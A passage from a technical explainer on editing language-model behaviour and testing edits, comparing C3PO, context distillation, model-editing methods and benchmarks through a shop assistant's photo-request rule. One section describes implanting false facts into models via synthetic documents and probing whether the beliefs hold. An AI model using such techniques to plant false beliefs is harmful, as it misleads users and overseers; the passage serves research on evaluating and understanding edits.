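Suppose the revised replies to a damage report ask for a photo 60% of the time and the normal replies 10% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model would ask in 60% of its replies. With $\beta = 0.5$ it would ask in 95%, and with the team's setting of 0.1 it would practically always ask. A single pass through the data will not raise the rate that far, but any increase is useful when the revising model follows the rule only some of the time. Training also amplifies every other difference between the two sets of replies. The revision prompt asked for an "amazing high-quality response", so if the revised answers were also longer or more polished, training would have amplified that too.

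### Adherence and unwanted change

The test used 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, each meant to apply only in some contexts. For each piece of feedback, the researchers trained a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each piece had 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts, spread over 32 categories. They held back a fifth of the prompts in each category for testing. The test prompts therefore came from the same categories as the training prompts, and prompts from new categories might be harder.

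For 14 pieces of feedback, a simple program could check whether a reply complied, for instance by measuring its length. For the rest, GPT-4 compared the new reply with the original model's reply on a scale from −1 to 1. In-scope adherence is the average of these scores. A score of 0.563 doesn't mean that 56.3% of replies complied, because a reply that follows the feedback scores zero if the original reply followed it equally well. Unwanted change is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. Random differences between two sampled replies can count as change, so even an unedited model might score a little above zero.

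| Method | In-scope adherence | Unwanted change | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with negatives | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

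Adding the original answers (the "negatives") to context distillation halved the unwanted change but lowered adherence by 0.10. Adding them to DPO cut the unwanted change by more than two thirds and raised adherence from 0.326 to 0.563. The rise in adherence is odd because the added term is meant to restrain the model. Perhaps DPO alone damaged the model's writing in general, and training on its own ordinary answers kept the text coherent enough for the effect of the feedback to be visible.

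C3PO and context distillation with negatives differ mainly in that C3PO uses preference pairs, while context distillation trains the model to imitate the revised answers. The pairs raised adherence by 0.196 and unwanted change by only 0.017, about one standard error. So the negatives were mostly responsible for limiting unwanted change, and the preference pairs offset the drop in adherence that the negatives would otherwise have caused.

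The prompting figures are probably out of date. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and the leading models of early 2026 followed conditions much better when the prompt told them to be selective.

The overall score for C3PO is

$$\frac{0.563 + (1 - 0.150)}{2} = 0.7065.$$

The ranking doesn't depend much on weighting the scores equally. Prompting overtakes C3PO only if adherence gets more than about 76% of the weight, and context distillation with negatives overtakes it only if adherence gets less than about 8%. Traffic is a poor basis for the weights unless the shop also decides how bad a missed photo request is compared with an unnecessary one. If 2% of the shop's messages report damage, weighting by traffic gives C3PO 0.844 and context distillation with negatives 0.857, but an assistant with no edit would score 0.98.

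### A stricter constraint and two adapters at once

The supervised terms in C3PO train on one sampled answer per prompt. Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter version for out-of-scope prompts, which trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token along that answer. The stricter version substantially reduced in-scope adherence, and they suggest that allowing subtle changes on out-of-scope prompts may help.

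The two versions have the same optimum if the sampled answers follow the original model's probabilities exactly, because the expected supervised loss then equals the KL divergence from the original model to the new one plus a constant. In practice, the team sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely tokens, so the answers didn't follow those probabilities exactly. One sampled answer is also a much noisier training signal than a full set of probabilities. If the team kept the weights of 0.2 and 0.1 that it had tuned for the sampled version, they may have imposed a stronger constraint with the KL penalty. A developer who switches to a KL penalty should therefore retune its weight before concluding that the penalty is too strict.

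Stephan and colleagues also tested whether two edits can be combined in one model. They trained separate adapters for 20 pieces of feedback, grouped them into 10 pairs and added the weights of each pair together. Adherence hardly fell, and the amount of unwanted change stayed the same. This would let a shop add a rule about gift cards without retraining the one about photos. But the experiment combined only two adapters at a time. Each adapter slightly changes the model's output on unrelated inputs, and these changes could build up across 50 rules. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when two rules apply to the same message and call for different replies.

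### Later work on learning from feedback

Most later methods for training on written feedback don't address scope. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists four challenges, none of which is keeping feedback within its intended scope: the quality of feedback models, the design of tools, hostile feedback and the lack of formal guarantees.

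*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on pairs of responses and feedback, so that it learns to produce a response that fits the feedback given as input. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applies context distillation to critiques, training the model to answer without a critique as it would after receiving one.

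*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the user's next message as feedback. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet." and complains. The method shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in the earlier reply. If a token's probability is $p$ without the complaint and $q$ with it, its training signal is $\log(q/p)$. Tokens that the complaint makes less probable get a negative signal, and training makes the model less likely to produce them.

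After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a broad knowledge test. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, one score for difficult prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. These general benchmarks do not measure whether a complaint about one conversation changed replies in similar ones. If a shop's staff typed "You should have asked for a photo" after a poor reply, the assistant would learn to ask in that situation, but the loss would include a policy question only if one occurred in the logs.

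### Training on the model's own replies

Ordinary context distillation trains the model on replies that it wrote with the rule in its prompt. Once the rule is gone, it may begin a reply differently and reach a point that never occurred in training. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, avoid it by training on replies that the model writes without the rule. The model in training is the student, and a frozen model with the instruction in its prompt is the teacher. For each student reply, the loss is

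$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid z, x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

At each token $t$, the loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, given the words the student has already written. To save computation, Ye and colleagues include only the student's 256 most likely tokens. They tested the method on long system prompts for medical questions and for spotting harmful text, and the table shows the accuracy on each.

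| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Distilled from teacher's replies | Distilled from student's replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
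| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Training on the student's replies also did less damage to the model's other abilities. When the team distilled the safety prompt into a Qwen model with 3 billion weights this way, its accuracy on medical questions stayed near the starting level, about 4 points higher than after training on the teacher's replies. Accuracy on those questions was 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% with one that changed along with the student. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) finds that giving the teacher a few sentences of general formatting instructions usually caused less damage on other datasets than giving it the correct answer to each problem. A rule like the shop's is closer to the general instructions.

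These instructions applied to every question in their task, so the experiments don't test a conditional rule. A natural extension would be to give the teacher the photo rule only for damage reports. For other messages, the loss would then be a KL penalty toward the original assistant, measured on replies the new assistant writes. This seems a promising way to combine on-policy training with C3PO's three kinds of data, but Ye and colleagues do not try it.

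On-policy training has trouble with behaviour that the student never shows. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 128 attempts. Training on the student's replies worked better than training on the teacher's for problems the model solved more than 60% of the time. For problems where all 128 attempts had failed, it gave only a marginal improvement, while training on the teacher's replies still helped a great deal. In a second experiment, the models learned invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. Longer answers took longer to learn from the student's replies, apparently because the student has to produce the beginning of an answer before it can get useful training on the rest. Length made little difference when the models trained on the teacher's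 replies.

The direction of the KL divergence probably adds to the problem. Suppose the first token of a photo request has a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 0.001 under the student. The gradient that raises the token's score is about 0.009 with the loss above, compared with an average of 0.9 for supervised training on the teacher's replies. If the shop's assistant almost never asks for photos, a short round of ordinary context distillation might be needed first.

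Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model finds the faulty part of its reply and the teacher rewrites only that part. If the assistant apologises for a broken mug and then promises a refund straight away, the apology stays and the model trains only on the words that replace the promise. On mathematics, programming and two interactive tasks, the method beat the strongest alternative by 2.65% to 7.46%, with smaller changes to the weights. Smaller changes may help contain an edit, but the tests measured only task performance, so they don't show whether a correction stayed within its scope.

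### When the rule returns to the prompt

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that leaving the old rule in the prompt after training, or putting it back as a precaution, often lowers accuracy. They distilled system prompts, game hints and mathematical advice into several models, then tested each model with and without the original text. Restoring the text made the model worse in 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The largest drop for a system prompt was on medical questions, where Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 65.3%. Before training, the model had scored 73.2% with the same prompt, so distillation had made it worse at using the prompt.

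The likely cause is that the on-policy loss only trains the student without the prompt, and nothing in it determines what the student does when the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues add a second term, called No-Context Anchoring:

$$L = L_{\text{on-policy}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)\big).$$

This term treats the student's probabilities without the prompt as fixed and moves the probabilities with the prompt toward them. The term adds one pass through the model per training step, and $\beta$ was usually 0.5. In the Llama case, it raised accuracy with the prompt to 75.3% and left accuracy without the prompt almost unchanged, at 74.7%.

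Wang and colleagues also report a harm rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong when the prompt returns. Anchoring lowered it in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. The harm rate somewhat overstates the problem because answers can change for other reasons. On one mathematics test it was 15.9%, although accuracy was nearly the same with and without the prompt, so random sampling probably accounts for many of the changes.

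Anchoring is a poor choice when the model still benefits from the prompt. In one game, the distilled model won 73.4% of the time without the hints and 86.5% with them. After anchoring, it won 74.5% of the time without them and 70.1% with them. All of these results come from single training runs.

The same experiments suggest that distillation gains less than the earlier table implies. Wang and colleagues averaged the last three checkpoints of each run. In seven of their eight system-prompt settings, the distilled model without the prompt scored lower than the original model with it. Ye and colleagues, in at least some of their experiments, reported the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the trained models' scores. The two teams also used different prompts, so checkpoint selection may explain only part of the difference in their results.

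The shop's simplest remedy is to delete the rule from the prompt once it is in the weights. If the rule might stay in the prompt, the shop should test the assistant with and without it there, on both damage reports and policy questions.

### Plain fine-tuning, done carefully

Plain fine-tuning has a poor reputation in research on editing facts, partly because of how researchers have used it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that existing code trained on one fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next. When they split 1,000 facts into five groups, success on the early groups fell as the model trained on later ones. Standard fine-tuning instead goes through all the examples several times in shuffled order. With one fine-tuning method on Llama-3-8B, switching to this procedure alone raised success on the edited questions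 from 75.3% to 99.7% and on rephrasings from 67.2% to 91.8%.

General ability was still poor, at 39.3% on a set of ordinary benchmarks, compared with 57.3% before editing. Updating the weights on batches of examples instead of one at a time recovered much of the loss. The researchers then looked for the best part of the model to train, testing five choices in each of Llama's 32 layers. Almost any of these 160 locations could store the new facts. Training early layers tended to give better results on rephrasings, while training later ones tended to preserve more general ability. Training only the output matrix of the feed-forward network in a later layer was usually a good compromise.

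After 3,000 edits with these changes, Llama's success rate was 99.0% on the edited questions and 75.8% on rephrasings, and it scored 57.0% on general ability. In these tests, the model wrote its own answers without being given the correct preceding words, help that may have inflated other results. The method also handled 100,000 edits, although success on rephrasings declined. In a separate test, it handled 1,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights. It did much worse on a second dataset, where the rephrased prompts start with irrelevant text. Success there ranged from 11.8% to 39.5%, depending on the model.

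A team with several hundred examples of one rule would normally shuffle and batch them anyway. The finding matters more when the team adds rules one at a time, since training on each in turn could erase the earlier ones. Mixing old examples into each new run or keeping a separate adapter for each rule avoids this.

General ability is a weak test of whether an edit changes only the answers it should. Yang and colleagues measured general ability with school-style questions, translation, sentiment and arithmetic, but a model could keep its scores on these while giving the new answer to every question that resembles an edited one. Gangadhar and Stratos used the same shuffled procedure, and their model still lost most of its old answers on similar prompts until they added unedited facts. Choosing the right layer and batch size may reduce this loss, but the shop would still need near-scope examples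 in its training data.

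## Testing whether the edit reaches new phrasings

The shop needs to know how far the photo rule extends beyond the messages used to teach it. A 95% hit rate could mean that the assistant recognises damage in any wording, or only that it has memorised its training messages. To find out which, a tester can group test messages by how much their wording differs from the training messages and measure the hit rate for each group.

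| Test | Example for the photo rule | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prompt | "My teapot arrived damaged.", taken from the training set | training changed the answer |
| Paraphrase | "The teapot I bought turned up broken." | the edit does not depend on the exact words |
| Added instructions | the same message after the shop's full system prompt, with "Reply in two sentences" | the edit survives the text that surrounds real messages |
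| Free generation | the assistant writes a whole reply and stops by itself | the photo request appears, and the rest of the reply does not undo it |
| Harder input | a long complaint about delivery which mentions, near the end, that the teapot pours from two places | the model can work out that the condition holds |
| Dependent task | "Write me a checklist of what to send you about my cracked lamp." | the model uses the rule in a kind of task it never trained on |

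The level at which the hit rate drops suggests what to fix. If the assistant handles paraphrases but stops mentioning the photo when the system prompt is added, training examples that include the system prompt might help, but more synonyms for "damaged" won't. Small drops can be chance, since with 100 messages and a hit rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The tester should also run the unedited assistant at every level.

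Free generation is a way to run and score a test, so the harder tests should use it too. Many published results come from tests without it.

### Why success fell from 96% to 38.5%

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces QAEdit, a test built from 19,249 questions in three public question-answering datasets. The researchers, who also wrote the fine-tuning study in the previous section, took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the model to correct one answer at a time, and asked the question again. Editing methods usually score about 96% on the edited question, but under realistic conditions six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat.

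QAEdit is only moderately harder than older benchmarks. Most of the fall came from four features of the usual test:

1. The tester asks the edited question in exactly the words used for editing, with nothing around it.
2. The tester feeds the model the correct tokens as it answers. Each prediction follows the right preceding words, whatever the model would have written itself.
3. The tester cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer.
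4. The score is the share of tokens that match, so a wrong answer can earn part of the marks.

One edit taught a model to answer "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?" with "April 1st". When the edited model generated text until it stopped on its own, it wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test cuts the answer off after "April 1st" and scores it as fully correct. In the realistic test, another model grades the whole answer and marks it wrong.

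A wrong answer can also earn credit when the tester supplies correct tokens and gives partial marks. QAEdit includes the question of whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose each first name and surname is one token, and the edited model would have written "Antonio Berni" on its own. It gets the first token wrong, but the tester supplies "Horacio", the model continues with "Coppola", and the answer scores 50%.

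Yang and colleagues measured these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. In the table of their results, each row adds one realistic condition to those above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT rewrite chosen weights directly, GRACE stores vectors for its edits, and WISE keeps edits in a second set of weights.

| Conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
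| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| The model writes its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge marks the answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides where to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Adding only the instruction "Please answer the question" with a "Q:" and an "A:" lowered GRACE's score by almost 60 points. The size of each drop depends on the order of the rows, though. The instruction also helps the model stop after a short answer, so without it FT-M scored 20.2% when the model chose where to stop.

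The judge is instructed to mark repeated answers wrong, which a user might not do. A model asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics fails if it writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row, even though the reply answers the question. Part of the fall to 38.5% therefore comes from models that give the new answer but keep repeating it. The shop's assistant should repeat itself less, because it is trained on complete replies that show where a reply ends.

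The next table compares the edited questions with rephrased ones, averaged over the methods and three models. ZsRE and CounterFact are the older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Edited question, usual test | Edited question, realistic | Rephrased question, usual test | Rephrased question, realistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
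| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |

On QAEdit, rephrasing the question lowered scores by 18 points in the usual test but only 4 in the realistic one. In most of the failures, the models could not give a clean answer even to the question they had trained on, so the new wording was not the cause. With Llama-2, GRACE scored higher on rephrased questions (8.7%) than on edited ones (1.2%), presumably because the rephrased question often failed to trigger the edit and the original model sometimes knew the answer.

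The shop could make the same mistakes if it checked replies with a script that searches for the word "photo". The script would pass "There is no need to send a photo". It would also pass "Please send us a photo. I have already refunded you in full", where the refund makes the request pointless. A person, or a second model given the written rule, has to read each reply in full.

### After a thousand edits

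Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. Average success on the edited questions fell to 9.3% under realistic conditions. They describe this as the average without FT-M, but the figures in their table average 9.3% only if FT-M is included. FT-M averaged 40.5% on the edited questions and 37% on rephrased ones. The other methods averaged about 3% on the edited questions.

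To find out when the edits disappeared, the team used MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20, and retested all the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high but fell quickly as the team added more batches. Later batches also started with lower success rates.

In a fine-tuning study that shuffled thousands of facts together, most of the edits to Llama persisted, so adding edits in sequence seems to do more harm than having many of them. Developers who train one rule after another should repeat the phrasing tests for every older rule after each new one.

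### Why a stored answer can fail under an instruction

The added instruction lowered the scores of most methods in the table above by only a few points, but in some cases the drop is much larger. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied models with several edited facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. The models recalled these facts when prompted with the sentence used for editing, but often failed to when a user asked a question or gave an instruction.

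The explanation concerns locate-then-edit methods such as MEMIT, which treat certain weight matrices as lookup tables. The vector that enters the matrix at the last token of "Apple" is the key, and the vector that comes out is the value. The editor searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix $W$ so that the key retrieves it. With keys $K$ and new values $V$, the change is

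$$\Delta W = (V - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of keys from ordinary text, which measures how much they vary in each direction. It is meant to protect other facts.

An instruction changes the key slightly, from $k$ to $k'$, and so shifts the output of the edit by

$$D = \lVert \Delta W (k' - k) \rVert.$$

Liu and colleagues compare this deviation, $D$, with a tolerance radius $R$, the largest random disturbance that can be added to the value while the model still gives the new answer in, say, 90% of trials. They propose that an edit carries over to a new wording when $D \le R$.

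In 200 test cases with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average radius was 92.9 for facts edited in isolation, but only 23.3 when one value was used for several facts about the same subject. The facts pulled the value in nearly perpendicular directions, so only a small region worked for all of them. The average deviation was 26.1, just outside this region.

That deviation is surprisingly large, because the keys hardly changed across wordings. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.88 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues attribute the deviation to $C$. The formula for the edit contains roughly the inverse of $C$, which enlarges differences in directions where ordinary keys vary little. If the variance in some direction is 0.01, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. When the researchers replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the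 average deviation fell to 17.4, inside the radius.

Their method, RoSE, combines this replacement with training on several wordings of each fact. On instruction-style questions it succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier method and 26.0% for the unedited model. On paraphrases the rates were 63.8%, 52.8% and 38.7%, respectively.

The paper calls the failure deterministic, which goes too far. The earlier method got three quarters of the instruction-style questions right even though its average deviation exceeded its average radius. Individual edits vary around these averages, and the radius describes random disturbances, whereas rewording moves the output in a particular direction. The account explains why some edits are fragile better than it predicts which ones will fail. It also fits MEMIT's modest losses in the tests by Yang and colleagues, since isolated edits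 have a much larger radius.

A LoRA adapter for the photo rule uses neither a subject key nor $C$, so the shop can apply only the advice to train on several wordings, including questions and instructions. The shop should be wary of the argument for removing $C$. Liu and colleagues consider $C$ redundant because different subjects have almost perpendicular keys, with a similarity of about 0.04. But a near-scope question about the same subject has nearly the same key as the edited fact, so the low similarity between subjects doesn't keep the edit from affecting it.

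### Questions that only depend on the edit

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt et al., 2024) defines a task that trains a model on one simple statement per behaviour, such as a sentence naming the capital of Mauritius, and tests it only on more complex text that requires the same knowledge. Later benchmarks generate such test items automatically and on a larger scale.

Chen and colleagues built UniEdit's 311,000 entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their program starts with an edited fact, adds neighbouring facts to form a chain, and picks one item in the chain as the answer. A chain that contains the whole edited fact tests generality, and a chain that contains only part of it, or none of it, tests locality. A language model then turns the chain into a sentence.

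One edit is the statement that the meteorite Alkali was discovered in Nevada. The model must then give the lowest temperature ever recorded in the place where Alkali was discovered, which is −50°F. In other items, the model must reverse the fact or judge whether two books have the same editor. If the model gets the temperature wrong, it may have absorbed the edit but lack the information about Nevada's record low. A tester can check by asking for Nevada's record low directly.

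The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Edited fact | Generality items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.7% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 69.0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 51.9% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% |
| SERAC | 99.0% | 83.7% |
| IKE | 93.5% | 89.5% |

GRACE recalled almost every edited fact, but it scored 51.9% on the questions that depended on those facts, only a tenth of a point above the baseline in the first row. AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of MEMIT, gained only about 3 points. IKE did best on the generality items. It puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, where the model can reason from them. SERAC's gate and answering model were trained on other edits, and their generality score dropped considerably when those edits covered only one field, such as chemistry.

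Items with more steps were generally harder for the edited models. Extra steps didn't make locality items harder, though, and sometimes made them easier, probably because a long question has less in common with the edit. A test set made only of many-step questions could therefore understate both the hit rate and the false activation rate.

### How deeply an implanted fact holds

UniEdit's items have short answers, but Slocum and colleagues looked for implanted facts in longer outputs and then tried to persuade the model that the facts were false. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared SDF, which trains on generated documents, with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 system prompts written by Claude.

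For the implanted claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, downstream tasks included writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. In the challenges, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, or had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

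| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream tasks | uses the fact | mostly fails | uses the fact, except the most absurd ones |
| Estimates several steps away | uses the fact | mostly fails | uses the fact |
| Challenge and debate | often abandons it | fails | keeps it, except many of the absurd ones |

A prompt thus works as well as SDF until someone objects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that the prompt-conditioned form of SDF falls between plain prompting and SDF. More reasoning did not undo SDF either. In the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, belief did not steadily decline in answers of up to 1,200 thinking tokens, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The facts also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

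For these scores, a judge decided whether each answer agreed more with the false fact or the true one, and skipped answers that fitted both. If 60 out of 100 answers agree with the false fact, 20 agree with the true one and 20 fit both, the score is 60 / 80 = 75%. This differs from the hit rate for the shop, where a reply that neither asks for a photo nor rules one out counts as a miss.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted facts as true, after either prompting or SDF. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes on 59 topics, including other implanted ones, and tested them on the sixtieth. These probes classified most of the false facts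 as false, but missed the most plausible SDF facts, which were all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. A probe might be detecting some quirk of the generated documents, so its classifying a fact as false doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

The plausibility of a fact to the original model predicted success fairly well, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. It is encouraging that the photo rule contradicts nothing a model knows about the world, but a rule about behaviour may not spread the way a fact does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports a less favourable result for SDF. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its answers to tangential ones or its behaviour in downstream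 tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect a downstream task.

The two results may be compatible. Code for an oven has to contain a temperature, so a model that has learned a false one will use it, whereas a critical view of factory farming doesn't determine how to do most tasks. The political conversations are the closer comparison for a rule about what to do, and their results are evidence for training on example replies rather than on documents alone.

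Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a clear-cut belief that can be checked. If so, the shop should choose tests that resemble what its assistant will do. It should include a debate about whether the photo rule exists only if customers are likely to start one.

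A model does better on all of these tests the more widely it applies the edit, but a conditional rule should apply only when its condition is met. One model trained with SDF learned that an ALS drug called Relyvrio had produced strong trial results, and it brought up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. An assistant that learned the photo rule as thoroughly might mention photos to a customer asking about delivery to Norway.

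## Testing whether the edit stays inactive when its condition is false

Questions about delivery to Norway are too easy a test of whether the photo rule stays inactive. A harder test starts with a message that meets the condition and changes only the part that makes the condition true. If the assistant still asks for a photo after the change, it is responding to something else in the message.

### Pairs that differ only in the condition

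| What changes | Condition true | Condition false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | "The jug is broken, and I'd like to return it." | "The jug isn't broken, but I'd like to return it." |
| Same subject, another question | "The spout of my new teapot has snapped off." | "Is the spout of my new teapot dishwasher-safe?" |
| Same word, another sense | "I've got a cracked lamp here." | "I've cracked how to assemble the lamp." |
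| Trigger removed | "Please resend my invoice. By the way, the vase has a chip in it." | "Please resend my invoice. By the way, the vase looks lovely in our hall." |

The assistant passes a pair if it asks for a photo in reply to the left-hand message and answers the right-hand one as it did before the edit. An assistant that asks everybody for a photo passes no pairs, and neither does one that never asks. Each row tests for a different shortcut. SERAC would have done badly on the second row, since it kept only a third of its old answers to other questions about an edited subject. In the last row, the tester replaces the chipped vase with something harmless instead of deleting the sentence, so that the two messages stay about the same length. (The patch study's invariance tests kept the review fixed and supplied a rule that didn't apply, which is impossible once a rule is in the weights.)

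A language model can write the second half of each pair, but it may also tidy the wording, which adds another difference between the two texts. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the rewriting model must leave everything else unchanged, even awkward phrasing, and can mark a change as infeasible. A second model judges each rewrite. If a rewrite fails, a stronger model gets one attempt to correct it, and the researchers discard it if it still fails.

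Negations need a further check because a negated sentence can leave the condition true. "The lid isn't damaged", for example, doesn't rule out a broken spout. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) used a model to check whether each negated claim reversed the meaning, read naturally and kept the same people and things. A separate call tested whether the original and the negation could both be true. If they could, the model tried again, up to three times. Varying the form of the negation also helps. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" for each question.

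*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives a usable prompt for generating questions about the same subject as an edit. The prompt specifies three questions per edit about the same person or place, all easy enough for the unedited model to answer, and excludes topics that other edits in the batch might cover. Likewise, if a shop has a separate rule about gift cards, the inactivity test for its photo rule should exclude questions about gift cards.

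### Comparing with the unedited model

Many published tests of locality compare the edited model's answers with reference answers instead of the unedited model's answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* shows how misleading this can be. On 2,000 locality questions from the ZsRE benchmark, the unedited Llama-3-8B agreed with the reference answer only about a third of the time. The table shows the results after 2,000 edits. The middle column is the usual score, the share of reference tokens the model predicts correctly when given the preceding ones. The last column is the share of questions for which the most likely next token stayed the same.

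| Model | Match with reference answers | Same next token as before the edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% |

In these four rows, the usual score improves as the model changes more, probably because 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to answer in the same short form as the references. On the CounterFact benchmark, weakening MEMIT's protection of other facts by a factor of 10,000 lowered the usual score only from 89.7% to 87.1%, but lowered the share of unchanged next tokens from 95.4% to 74.1%.

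The next-token measure covers only the first token of the answer, so it counts a harmless switch from "The" to "It" as a change and misses a photo request in the last sentence of a reply. The shop would do better to have a judge compare whole replies. If it samples replies at random, it should also have the judge compare pairs of replies from the unedited assistant. If the judge finds a meaningful difference in 4% of those pairs and in 7% of pairs that match an edited reply with an unedited one, only about 3 percentage points are due to the edit.

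An average can hide changes that go in opposite directions. Suppose the probability of a photo request rises from 0.10 to 0.30 on half of the policy questions and falls from 0.30 to 0.10 on the other half. The average change is zero, although the probability has changed by 0.20 on every message. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) found a similar pattern on facts that the edits had not touched. The test gave the model a passage that contradicted what it knew and measured, in log odds, how strongly it preferred the passage's answer to its own. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, the average shift was −2.70, but the median was −6.06, because some facts had moved a long way in the opposite direction. The standard deviation across facts fell from 12.08 to 5.56, so the model treated very different facts more alike than before. Testers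 should therefore look at the change on each message, or at least report the average absolute change.

### Four combinations of edit and query

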